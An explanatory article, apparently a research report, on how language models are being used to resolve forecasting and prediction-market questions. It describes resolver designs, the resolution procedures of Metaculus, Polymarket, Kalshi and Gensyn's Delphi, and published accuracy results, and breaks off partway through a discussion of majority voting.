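# Language models as resolution judges for questions about AI progress

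## What does it mean to resolve a forecasting question, and who normally decides?

A forecasting question is about a future event and is worded precisely enough that somebody can later check the answer. People post such questions on forecasting websites, where participants give probabilities and earn scores, and on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event occurs. Somebody then has to decide what happened. That decision, usually YES or NO, is the question's resolution, and the person or system that makes it is the resolver. Resolvers have nearly always been people, but researchers and market operators have recently begun to try using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the questions to be resolved are about AI itself, such as whether a model has reached a certain score on a standard test or proved a famous conjecture.

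### From the wording to the score

In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament for forecasting programs. One of its questions illustrates how resolution usually works: "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" Anthropic makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense uses the designation to mark a supplier as a security risk.

A title like that is not enough to judge by, so the question's author also has to write resolution criteria, which are the rules for what counts as YES, by when, and according to which sources. The date here is a single day, so the question would resolve NO if officials imposed the label in March and withdrew it in April. The criteria should name a source, such as an official government notice, and cover the awkward cases. For example, if a court suspended the label without cancelling it, two careful readers could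 disagree about whether Anthropic was still "designated". If the criteria don't cover this, those readers are forecasting different events.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* gives question authors advice on all this, including what to do if the named source stops publishing. It also includes a test that the site credits to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting: could a genuine clairvoyant who saw the future tell you definitively whether the criteria came true? One of the site's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" There is no agreed way to distinguish types of AI goals, so seeing the future would not settle the question.

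Once the question opens, forecasters enter probabilities until the closing date. The programs in this tournament had an hour and a half for each question. Later the resolver checks what happened against the criteria. Metaculus resolved this question YES.

Sometimes neither YES nor NO fits, and the resolver cancels the question so that no forecast on it counts, which is generally called annulment. Metaculus labels such a question "Ambiguous" when the facts are too unclear and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them.

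For a yes-or-no question, a common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability and the outcome. Over N questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to YES on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the question resolved YES and 0 if it resolved NO. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave the Anthropic question 80% would get (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (The tournament itself used a different score, built on logarithms and on comparison with other entrants, but it depends on the verdict just as much.)

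The outcome in that formula is whatever the resolver entered. Had Metaculus mistakenly entered NO, the same 80% forecast would have scored 0.64. One such mistake in a hundred questions adds 0.006 to that forecaster's average, which is more than the gap between some good forecasts. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus gives Brier scores of 0.107 and 0.108 for two methods of combining its users' forecasts. A wrong verdict hurts similar forecasters about equally, so a ranking can stay the same despite some random errors. Errors that are mostly in the same direction are more likely to change it.

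### Who decides now

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a public question on the site, and question writers may not reserve that power for themselves. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract. Administrators follow the written text wherever a reasonable reading allows it, and the criteria override anything in the background section that conflicts with them. If a named source no longer exists, administrators try to find a functional equivalent. They can clarify an open question but are wary of doing so, because a clarification that changes the meaning is unfair to people who forecast on the old one. They can also reverse a resolution that was wrong on the information available at the time. For the few questions it considers most important, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority over that one resolution. Forecasters can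 argue in the comments, but under the competition rules Metaculus decides "at its sole discretion".

On Manifold, by contrast, where people trade mainly in play money, whoever creates a market also decides how it resolves, which its founders, James, Stephen and Austin, presented as a selling point. Manifold's guide for moderators allows them to intervene only in limited cases. They may resolve an obvious case if the creator has gone inactive, or if an active creator ignores a reminder for a day. If the meaning of the criteria is in doubt and the creator cannot be persuaded to act, three moderators must agree unanimously on a reading, or they cancel the market. They may correct a verdict that everyone agrees is wrong, but they leave a poor one in place if it is defensible. Unless the fraud is very obvious, they are also to let the verdict stand, at least the first time, when a creator has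 made a large profit from an ambiguous call, and to give the creator a warning and the benefit of the doubt.

Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange where traders use real money. Each contract names a "source agency", such as a sports league or a government statistics office. According to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, the company's own markets team completes the resolution, usually within about three hours of the outcome becoming known, though it can take more than twelve hours if the source is slow. Some contracts settle an awkward outcome at the last fair market price or with an even split, where Metaculus would probably annul the question. An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases, according to Kota's (2026) Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

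Polymarket has the most elaborate arrangement. Its contracts are pieces of code on a blockchain that cannot access outside information by themselves, so they rely on an oracle, a mechanism that reports real-world outcomes, to determine payouts. Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA, which is "optimistic", meaning that the first report stands unless somebody objects.

Under the procedure Polymarket describes, a proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone then has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out. A first challenge only restarts the process with a new proposal. If someone challenges that too, the question goes to holders of UMA's cryptocurrency, who debate the evidence on a chat server for a day or two and then vote. A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve, compared with roughly two hours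 for an undisputed one.

UMA's financial incentives are meant to keep participants honest. According to UMA's guidance for disputers, they receive half of the proposer's bond if they turn out to be right and lose their own bond if they are wrong. Voting power depends on the number of tokens a voter holds (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Voters submit secret votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24, so that nobody can copy the early ones. Those who end up on the wrong side lose part of their stake. UMA calls this a Schelling point mechanism, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Each voter does best by picking the answer that the others will pick, and the design assumes that the truth is the easiest answer to converge on. That assumption seems weaker when the truth is a matter of interpretation.

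In some Polymarket markets, only approved addresses can propose an outcome, although Polymarket still tells users that anyone can. UMA introduced the contract that allows this restriction in September 2025, and the list had 177 addresses by that November. Anyone can still challenge a proposal. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires a proposer to have at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with the month before. The comparison covers only two months and comes from the company that made the change, but the direction is plausible.

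Polymarket needs no judge for bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will go up or down within a set period. A data service called Chainlink supplies an average price at the start and at the end, and code compares the two. Few questions about AI have a comparable data feed.

### How often human resolution breaks down

In June 2026, a Polymarket contract on a peace deal with Iran stalled with $345 million at stake. The parties had reached an interim agreement, but the contract's rules already required a "permanent" peace. Everyone could read the agreement, but traders disagreed about whether it met that requirement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

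Kota puts the share of UMA proposals that are disputed at about 1.5%. But The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reported more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets so far in 2026, already above the total for 2025. The same article cited a finding that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes, so a verdict can depend on a small number of voters.

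Metaculus's annulment rate gives a rough idea of how often its questions fail. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. That figure presumably includes "Ambiguous" resolutions, since the site had no separate label for annulment before April 2023. The rate has not obviously improved over time. In the Spring 2026 tournament that contained the Anthropic question, Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, or 9%.

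Annulment is often the right response to a question that can't be resolved as written, and the question's author may or may not be at fault. When Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 machine-written questions by hand, the expert annulled three. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection that one of them relied on. For the other two, the sources that the criteria allowed had never published the required figures. These rates therefore measure how often questions can't be resolved, but not how often human resolvers give wrong answers to questions that can be.

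AI was one of seventeen categories in the Metaculus tournament, alongside elections, sports and petrol prices, and the published count of annulments isn't broken down by category. The annulment rate for questions about AI progress could be well above 9%, or below it.

### Why anyone would hand this to a machine

Resolving questions carefully takes time. The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. Metaculus rejects most proposed questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so the time needed to judge questions already limits what people can ask there.

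Thirteen minutes per question adds up, because it takes hundreds of questions to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. On events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% will average a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% will average 0.22. The gap is only 0.01, while luck moves the difference between their scores by about 0.09 on a single question. It therefore takes around 340 independent questions before the better forecaster's lead is twice its standard error, a usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. At 13 minutes each, judging them would take over 70 hours. Bosse and colleagues had 1,499 questions, which would have taken some 325 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. They had language models resolve the whole set, at an accuracy they estimate at about 95%, and used the human expert only for the sample of 100. None of the twelve topics in their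 set was AI.

Polymarket handled more than $33 billion in trades in 2025, and Kota argues that a staff like Kalshi's cannot keep up with the thousands of simultaneous markets on a decentralised platform. Token votes are also slow and expensive, whereas Kota cites a cost of about half a cent per resolution for a language-model bot built by UMA. On a Metaculus question open since December 2023, forecasters have given a 70% chance that AI will be resolving the site's yes-or-no questions by 2030, and an 85% chance by 2035 (Metaculus, 2023).

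### Resolving is a different task from forecasting

Resolving a forecasting question means deciding whether an event happened, given the question's criteria and the evidence. Most of the large literature on language models and prediction is about forecasting whether an event will happen, so most of it doesn't directly show whether models can resolve questions. Kota distinguishes the two tasks by the skills they require. A forecaster needs calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance should occur about 70% of the time. A resolver's work is closer to fact-checking, which involves finding the relevant evidence and deciding whether it supports a particular claim.

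Models have become strong forecasters. In the Spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by only 1.25 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus could not distinguish the 2026 lead from chance. But the programs in that tournament never had to decide whether an interim deal was "permanent" or whether the criteria allowed a particular source.

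Forecasting and resolving have opposite rules about evidence. Many studies test forecasting on questions that have already resolved, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such work, repeatedly warns that the answer can leak into what the model reads. Such a leak ruins a forecasting test, but a resolver is supposed to find the answer. Its mistakes come from missing the answer, trusting the wrong page, or misreading the criteria.

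## How does a language model resolve a question, step by step?

A model resolver is a language model combined with ordinary software. The software gives the model the question, the resolution criteria and a set of instructions called a prompt. In most designs, the model can also search the web. The model then returns a verdict in a fixed format that the software can read.

Suppose somebody asks, "Will an AI model score at least 90% on MathTest by June 30, 2026?", where MathTest is an imaginary mathematics benchmark. The criteria require the score to appear on the organisers' public leaderboard by the end of June 30 and exclude scores that developers announce themselves. On June 24, a company announces that its new model has scored 92%, and news sites repeat the figure. The organisers run the test themselves and post a score of 91% on July 2. The resolver starts work on July 10. The right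 answer is NO, because the leaderboard showed no score of 90% or higher on June 30, but most results from a quick search will point to YES.

### Reading the criteria

The company's 92% fits the question's title but not its criteria, so the resolver has to follow the criteria over the title. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tell their resolver to be "extremely literal" about the criteria, even when that goes against a reasonable interpretation of the question.

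In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Chainlink, the company whose price data settles some Polymarket bets, describes a test system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each question with explicit dates before searching. The MathTest question might become "Did the MathTest leaderboard show a score of 90% or more at any time up to 23:59 UTC on June 30, 2026?" Chainlink added this step because the model often lost track of when a web page was written relative to the event. It reports that rewriting consistently improved accuracy, but gives no figure for the gain. Rewriting also adds a risk, because if the new question left out the leaderboard, every later stage would answer the wrong question.

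FutureSearch made its resolver's job easier by screening the questions. Before accepting a draft, it had another AI agent judge whether a machine could resolve it, and kept only those rated "very certainly yes". This and other filters reduced 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions. The questions that people write about AI progress don't go through such filters, so they would probably be harder to resolve than FutureSearch's.

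### Finding evidence that counts

FutureSearch's resolver is a web agent. The model writes a search query, reads the results, decides what to look up next, and repeats this until it has enough for a verdict. Its prompt includes instructions to try hard to find the source named in the criteria and not to stop at a search snippet. Despite this, Bosse and colleagues found that the system's main model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, tended to take Google's snippets at face value without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. On the MathTest question, that would mean accepting the company's 92%.

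The named source can also be harder to read than the news about it. Most of the agents that Bosse and colleagues had tried struggled with pages that require filling in a search box or clicking to load data, and with finding figures in long PDFs. They usually managed because the same information appeared elsewhere. Many AI leaderboards are interactive tables, so this problem may affect benchmark questions more than most. For MathTest, the information available elsewhere is largely press coverage of the score that the criteria exclude.

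Chainlink's system uses a search service such as Perplexity to find relevant pages, then collects their full text and gives that to the model instead of snippets.

In Kota's experiment, the software did all the searching. It sent the search engine Exa a single query, which combined the words "What is the result of this question" with the question's text. It then gave every model the same titles, dates and extracts from up to ten sources. This is a good way to compare how models reason, since none of them can win by searching better, but it would be a worse way to run a real market. If the search for MathTest returned ten news stories and no leaderboard, every model would lack it and none could go and look for it.

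### Checking the dates

Resolvers work after the deadline, when the relevant pages may have changed. By July 10 the MathTest leaderboard shows 91%, so even a resolver that finds the right page could get the wrong answer.

One FutureSearch question with this difficulty asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on certain web pages between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro opened the current page, saw a "last updated" date within that period, and resolved the question on that basis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Depending on the prompt, it either recognised that the current page wasn't enough to resolve the question or found copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A resolver for the MathTest question would also need an archived copy, from as late on June 30 as possible.

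Kota's software instead drops any source published more than a day after the market's resolution date. This would correctly remove the organisers' post of July 2. It would also remove a later article explaining what the leaderboard had shown on June 30, even though a real resolver would want to read it.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They told the models to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but a prompt can't enforce that. A model with live web access could still come across a report of the outcome, so some of the models' agreement with UMA might come from having read its verdict.

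### Giving a verdict

Each of Kota's models returns YES or NO, an explanation that cites its sources, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model writes the confidence as part of its answer rather than calculating it separately, so researchers have to compare it with actual outcomes before relying on it.

The models had no option to answer that the evidence was insufficient. One of Kota's questions asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level before 2026. All ten sources in the packet were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The three models reasoned that a forecast doesn't show that the index crossed that level, and all answered NO, but the index had crossed it. Kota suggests letting models abstain in such cases. UMA's bot already has a similar option, "Too Early".

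FutureSearch instructs the model to write an argument strong enough to convince somebody who "just lost a bunch of money betting on this question", and to include every link and the exact wording of every search. The model is then told to imagine that it made one subtle mistake and to identify where. A person can check a verdict like that quickly, but because the prompt doesn't request a confidence number, software can't sort the verdicts as easily.

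A good answer on MathTest might be NO, with a confidence of 0.85. The explanation would be that the criteria exclude the company's 92% and that an archived leaderboard from the afternoon of June 30 shows a top score of 88%. Under weaknesses, the model should list the possibility that the organisers added a score that evening, which the archive wouldn't show.

In the published prompt, the answer options are YES and NO, and annulment appears only as a possible weakness. Gemini 3 Pro on its own would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions.

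### Combining several verdicts

The same model can give different answers to the same question. Two of FutureSearch's Gemini agents had identical prompts but gave different answers on 70 questions, or nearly 5%. Wen and colleagues ran every model three times on each disputed market. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the markets, but GPT-4o on only 64%. Most designs therefore collect several verdicts and combine them by vote.

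FutureSearch uses three Gemini 3 Pro agents, one of them with a different prompt. If all three agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, Opus 4.5 also reviews the question. This happened on 131 questions, and Opus overrode the Gemini majority on about a quarter of them. It also made all five of the system's annulments. Opus never reviewed the other 1,368 questions, so nothing later in the process would catch a mistake that all three Gemini agents made, such as accepting the news stories about MathTest.

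Kota used models from three developers (OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta), partly hoping they would make different mistakes. The thesis lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5 nano in the methods but as GPT-4o in the results. One version of the system takes a simple majority, and another gives more weight to confident votes, so one high-confidence vote can outweigh two low-confidence ones. The two methods gave different verdicts on only 8 of the 1,189 questions. Kota also tried a debate, in which each model received the other two's arguments and could change its answer, but this scored lower than voting.

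A system can also use the votes to decide when to call in a human, which is known as escalation. Kota ranks questions by a score:

score = u + c

where u is 1 if the three models agree and 0 if they don't, and c is their average confidence. Suppose that on MathTest two models say NO with confidences of 0.85 and 0.80, and the third says YES with 0.90. Their average confidence is 0.85 and they disagree, so the score is 0.85. Had the third model said NO with the same confidence, the score would be 1.85. A unanimous verdict never ranks below a split one, however confident the models in the split are.

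Under the strictest policy Kota considers, the system accepts a verdict only if the models are unanimous and their average confidence is above 0.91, and sends all other questions to a person. This would have automated 47% of the questions. Kota used the same questions to choose the cut-off and to evaluate it, so it may work less well on new ones. Only ten of the questions in the thesis were about science and technology, too few to show whether 0.91 is a sensible cut-off for questions about AI.

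### Committing to a judge before trading starts

In all these designs, whoever runs the system could change the model or the prompt after people have placed their bets. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes a way to prevent this in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. A market's creator would specify the exact model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult, and record them on a blockchain, where nobody can quietly alter them. Traders could read these details before deciding whether to bet. The specified model would then resolve the market using that prompt, and its answer would determine the payouts.

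Hall wants a resolver to have four properties. It should resist manipulation, so that nobody can win by bribing a voter or editing a web page. It should be reasonably accurate. Traders should be able to see how it works before they bet, which Hall calls "ex ante transparency". It should also be "credibly neutral", meaning that people have good reason to believe it doesn't favour any trader or outcome. Hall argues that a committed model does well on all four. It has no tokens at stake and can't be bribed, and an attacker would have to plant stories in its sources or tamper with its training data long in advance.

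However, a committed model would have reached the same result in some of Hall's own examples of bad resolutions. One contract on the end of a US government shutdown depended on when a particular government website showed that it was over. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, 2025, but the site didn't change until the 13th, and traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A committed model instructed to follow that website would also have ruled against them, because the fault was in the criteria.

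Hall accepts that models will make mistakes but argues that traders can account for a model's known habits: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." This is in tension with Hall's earlier complaint in the same essay that unreliable resolution makes prices reflect guesses about the ruling as well as the chance of the event. If traders expect a model to be too generous to AI companies' announcements, the price of a MathTest contract will include that expectation. That may satisfy the traders, but it will mislead anyone who reads the price as a forecast of AI progress. Still, a known bias is easier to correct for than the votes of a few large token holders.

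Committing to a model and a prompt doesn't fully determine the verdict either, since FutureSearch's identical agents disagreed on nearly 5% of questions. Traders would also need to know how many times the model will run and how its answers will be combined. (Providers retire old models as well, which is a problem for questions that stay open for years.)

Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised infrastructure for AI, has a version of the idea that keeps a human vote. In Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a committed model gives the first answer, and token holders can overturn it only with a large majority. Gensyn defines neutrality to mean that, given the facts, the first answer doesn't depend on who has bet what. Let ε be the chance that the model is wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. An attacker who wants to overturn a correct answer needs a share α of the votes.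 If the model is already wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which takes 1 − α. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as

δ = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

The first term is the chance that the model is right, multiplied by how easy it is to overturn a right answer. The second is the chance that the model is wrong, multiplied by how easy it is to protect a wrong answer. Raising α lowers the first term and raises the second, so the best α is 1 − ε, where the two are equal. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the vote should require a 95% majority, and δ is 0.0475. If attackers can influence the first answer, as they can when the proposer is a trader, the best possible δ is 0.5, with a simple majority.

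The calculation assumes that every voter except the attacker knows the truth and votes for it. This assumption is reasonable for a question about rainfall, but less so for a question about whether a proof counts as an AI's own work when a mathematician guided it. Honest voters would disagree about that, so a 95% majority would be almost impossible to reach. The model's first answer would effectively be final, even on a question where its chance of error is much higher than 5%.

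### Delphi, where a model settles real bets

Gensyn also runs Delphi, a platform where AI models settle every market. It launched on April 22, 2026, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). A market's creator chooses the model and earns 1.5% of the trading volume once the market settles.

Hall and Gensyn both have ties to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Hall works with its research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. Its cryptocurrency arm, a16z crypto, led Gensyn's $43 million funding round in 2023 and a $16.7 million round in October 2025. Hall's essay doesn't mention Gensyn, and the connection doesn't make the argument wrong, but a16z stands to gain if markets adopt the idea. Chainlink and UMA also sell oracle services, so much of the enthusiasm for model resolvers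 comes from companies with a commercial interest in them.

People who create markets on Delphi also write the prompts that will settle them. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that these creators know the edge cases better than Gensyn does, but that vague prompts were the easiest way to get a wrong settlement during testing. Gensyn therefore provides templates with places for definitions, sources and edge cases. The templates cover sports, politics, crypto, economics, science and culture, so a question about an AI benchmark would presumably use the science one.

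There are three tiers of settlement:

- **Foundation models.** A commercial model such as Gemini or Claude settles the market. This is the fastest option.
- **REE.** An open model runs inside Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment, which lets other people repeat the computation exactly.
- **Hosted REE.** A specialist provider runs REE on the creator's behalf.

Ordinary AI hardware splits its arithmetic across many processors, and the order in which their results are combined can vary between runs. This causes tiny rounding differences that can build up until the model writes something different. REE keeps the order the same in every run. Each run produces a receipt containing the model's name, the full prompt and a hash, a short fingerprint of the computation. Anyone can repeat the run and check that the hashes match.

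Gensyn's chief executive, Ben Fielding, told The Block that anyone can rerun the model's reasoning to verify a result, but this is true only for the two REE tiers. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, written for the test version of Delphi, says that nobody can repeat a commercial model's run exactly, so traders have to trust the creator and the model's provider. In that version, according to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, creators ran the prompt themselves, pasted in the reply and selected the winning outcome. If a creator didn't do this within 24 hours, traders got their money back and the creator lost the initial stake.

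The REE models on the test version had a different weakness in that they couldn't use the internet. Gensyn's *Create a Market* gives the example of a question about whether it rained in Los Angeles on a certain day. The creator looks up the rainfall and pastes it at the end of the prompt, and the model only has to decide whether 0.02 inches is more than zero. The receipt proves that the model did this correctly, but not that the creator copied the right figure. If the creator of a MathTest market pasted in the company's 92% and labelled it as the leaderboard score, the model would answer YES and the receipt would still be valid. Traders could see the pasted figure and object, but they would have to check the leaderboard themselves.

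Gensyn warns that the current version of REE may fail to reproduce some receipts from earlier versions, so people would need to keep the old software, part of which is proprietary, to check an old verdict. REE also handles only models of up to 72 billion parameters, which excludes the strongest ones. A creator who wants a verdict that others can reproduce therefore can't use a leading commercial model.

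### Other uses so far

UMA's bot has a more limited role on Polymarket. According to Morgan, in *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%*, it proposes answers that people can still dispute. Kota writes that one component sends each question either to a program that fetches data directly or to a model that searches the web, and another compares the answer with the current price on Polymarket. The comparison should catch some blunders, but it also lets bets influence the verdict, which violates Gensyn's definition of neutrality. If most traders had believed the headlines about MathTest, the price would have counted against a correct NO.

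FutureSearch's system shows that a model resolver lets researchers ask large numbers of questions about one-off events. Earlier forecasting benchmarks either relied on people to write and curate the questions or drew them from regularly published data, such as economic indicators and sports statistics, which code can check.

When the creator of a Manifold market clarifies the criteria in the comments, a language model adds a summary of the clarification to the question's description. The creator still decides the outcome, but traders may rely on the summary, so an inaccurate one could mislead them about what they are betting on. On Metaculus and Kalshi, staff still decide the outcome.

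## How often do model resolvers get the answer right?

The published overall accuracy of model resolvers ranges from about 60%, for an early prototype, to about 95%. On the easiest subjects, such as sports, accuracy can exceed 99%. The tests differ in their questions, their models and the evidence available to the models. Most also measure accuracy against official verdicts, which can be wrong.

An accuracy of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because most forecasting questions resolve NO. A program that always answered NO would have scored about 71% on FutureSearch's questions and 59% on Kota's.

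### FutureSearch's check by an expert

Bosse and colleagues compared their system's verdicts with the expert's on the random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. The system answered YES once when the right answer was NO, and NO once when the right answer was YES. In the other two cases, the expert annulled the question and the system didn't.

A sample of 100 leaves a lot of room for luck. Bosse and colleagues assume beforehand that every error rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and then update on the sample. After k errors in n questions, this gives an estimate of

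(k + 1) / (n + 2) = 5/102 = 4.9%

with a 95% chance that the true rate is between 1.6% and 9.8%. Across all 1,499 questions, that means about 73 wrong verdicts, but the number could be as low as 24 or as high as 147.

The expert had help from AI, and so could have made some of the same mistakes as the resolver. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, gives a formula for how an imperfect checker distorts a measured accuracy:

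r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true accuracy and r is the accuracy the expert reports. The expert accepts a share s of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones. If the expert accepted every right answer and half of the wrong ones, a resolver that was right 92% of the time would appear to be right 96% of the time, because the expert would miss four of the eight errors in every hundred answers. Nothing suggests that this expert was so careless, and the longest check took 55 minutes. But the 4.9% estimate and its interval assume that the expert made no mistakes.

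### Tests against official verdicts

Kota took 1,189 questions from KalshiBench, a collection of settled Kalshi markets that Nel (2025) presented in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, and treated Kalshi's resolutions as the right answers. DeepSeek V3 matched them on 82.42% of the questions, OpenAI's model on 82.34% and Meta's Llama 3.3 on 81.24%. The confidence-weighted vote matched them on 83.43%.

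Many of these questions come in pairs from the same market, such as two questions about whether different companies would go public. Counting each market only once leaves 703 questions and an accuracy of 81.9%, with a 95% interval from 78.9% to 84.6%. The system got one question right and the other wrong in 67 of the 486 paired markets.

The thesis is unclear about whether its OpenAI model was GPT-5 nano or GPT-4o. The two were released more than a year apart, so the 82.34% figure can't show whether newer models resolve questions better.

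Kota compares these scores with 69.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, described as the best earlier result on KalshiBench. That figure measures forecasting. Nel told five models to act as "an expert forecaster" and gave them only the question and its criteria. All the questions closed after the models' training data ended. Kota writes that these models could search the web, but Nel's account doesn't mention any search. The gap between 69.3% and 83.43% therefore mostly reflects the advantage of having evidence about what happened, and doesn't show that Kota's models are better resolvers than Opus 4.5.

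Chainlink tested GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes and reports 89.3% accuracy. The system was right on 99.7% of sports questions, 85.0% of cryptocurrency questions and 84.3% of political ones. Official sources publish a final score within minutes of a game ending, while a political development may have no clear end. Chainlink used only markets with more than $100,000 in trades, and Kota points out that such events get a lot of news coverage. Kota adds that Chainlink didn't exclude events from before GPT-4o's knowledge cut-off, so some of the answers may have been in its training data.

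*UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025) reports that UMA's bot was right on about 78% of more than 3,000 Polymarket markets. UMA also reports 95% accuracy when markets that resolved as an even split or as "Too Early" are excluded. It attributes the difference mainly to caution, because the bot is designed to hold back when it can't fully defend an answer. Such errors delay a payout but don't send money to the wrong people. *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (UMA, 2025) reports that a prototype from about a year earlier was only 60% accurate.

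The bot's accuracy varies by subject much as Chainlink's does. It was right on 99.3% of markets about sports and asset prices, but for these it can usually run a program to fetch the score or price, so the language model has little to judge. On "mention markets", which ask how often a speaker will say a particular word, it was right 72% of the time, even with the "Too Early" cases left out.

The bot also had help from people. According to *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025), the bot starts work only after a human has proposed an answer, which suggests that the outcome is already known. It also marks its answer as unsafe if Polymarket's price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite outcome. A resolver working alone, or on a question that nobody trades, would lack this help and might do worse.

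UMA compares the bot with a human record of 98.2%, which is the share of proposals that nobody disputed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and blockchains, mistakenly reports that number as the accuracy of human answers. It counts unnoticed errors as successes and correct proposals that were challenged as failures. Challengers have only two hours and must risk a bond, so some errors in small markets probably get through. None of these tests measures how often human resolvers are wrong, so it is hard to say how far models fall short of them.

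Wen and colleagues measured how often five models agreed with UMA's final verdict on 259 disputed markets, using the majority of three runs for each model. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed on 89.6%, Alibaba's Qwen Max on 89.2%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 88.0%, GPT-4o on 78.4%, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search on 71.4%. The top three differ by at most four markets, so their order means little, but their lead over the two OpenAI models is too large to be luck.

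The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on 86% of the markets, compared with 64% for ordinary GPT-4o, but it agreed with UMA less often. Getting the same answer from several runs of a model is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

The best models did better on disputed markets than Kota's did on ordinary ones. One possible reason is that the answer to a disputed question may be obvious by the time the market resolves, since UMA says that more than 80% of disputes arise because somebody proposed an answer too early. The models could also have come across reports of UMA's verdict, which would inflate their scores.

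| Test | Questions | Evidence | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 1,499 machine-written, 100 checked | Live search by the models | Human expert | About 95% |
| Kota | 1,189 from Kalshi | Up to ten extracts, the same for every model | Kalshi's verdict | 82.4% for the best model, 83.4% for the best vote |
| Chainlink | 1,660 from busy Polymarket markets | Full pages from a search service | Polymarket's outcome | 89.3% |
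| UMA | Over 3,000 from Polymarket | Search, direct data and market prices | Final resolution | 78%, or 95% without early and split cases |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | Live search by the models | UMA's verdict | 71% to 90%, depending on the model |

### Why 95% and 83% can both be true

The gap between FutureSearch's 95% accuracy and Kota's 83% is too large to be explained by sampling luck. FutureSearch's interval starts at about 90%, and Kota's ends below 85%. The two tests differ in at least three ways that could contribute to the gap.

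FutureSearch chose its questions partly because they were easy to resolve, and kept only about one in nine draft questions. Kota used questions that people had written for a real exchange. The choice of questions alone can change a system's score. Chainlink's system would have scored about 95% on a set that was 70% sports and 30% politics, and 89% with those proportions reversed.

The models also had different access to evidence. FutureSearch's agents searched the live web in mid-January 2026, at least two weeks after the last deadline, and could keep searching until they found something. Kota's models got the results of one search and couldn't run another. With only those results, three models from different developers scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other, which suggests that the evidence limited them more than their reasoning did. When Wen and colleagues let models search for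 themselves, the best and worst scored 18 points apart on the same questions.

FutureSearch also used stronger models than Kota. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 were among the best available at the end of 2025, while Kota's models were cheaper or older. Opus did better than Gemini on the question about road-safety grants, so the choice of model can matter even between strong ones.

No published experiment changes only one of these things at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. Running FutureSearch's agents on Kota's questions would help. Until somebody does, 95% looks optimistic for unscreened questions, at least with models of that generation.

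### Do more models help?

In theory, combining several models should help a lot. Suppose three resolvers are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three resolvers are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote would be right 91.4% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding more independent resolvers would improve the accuracy further.

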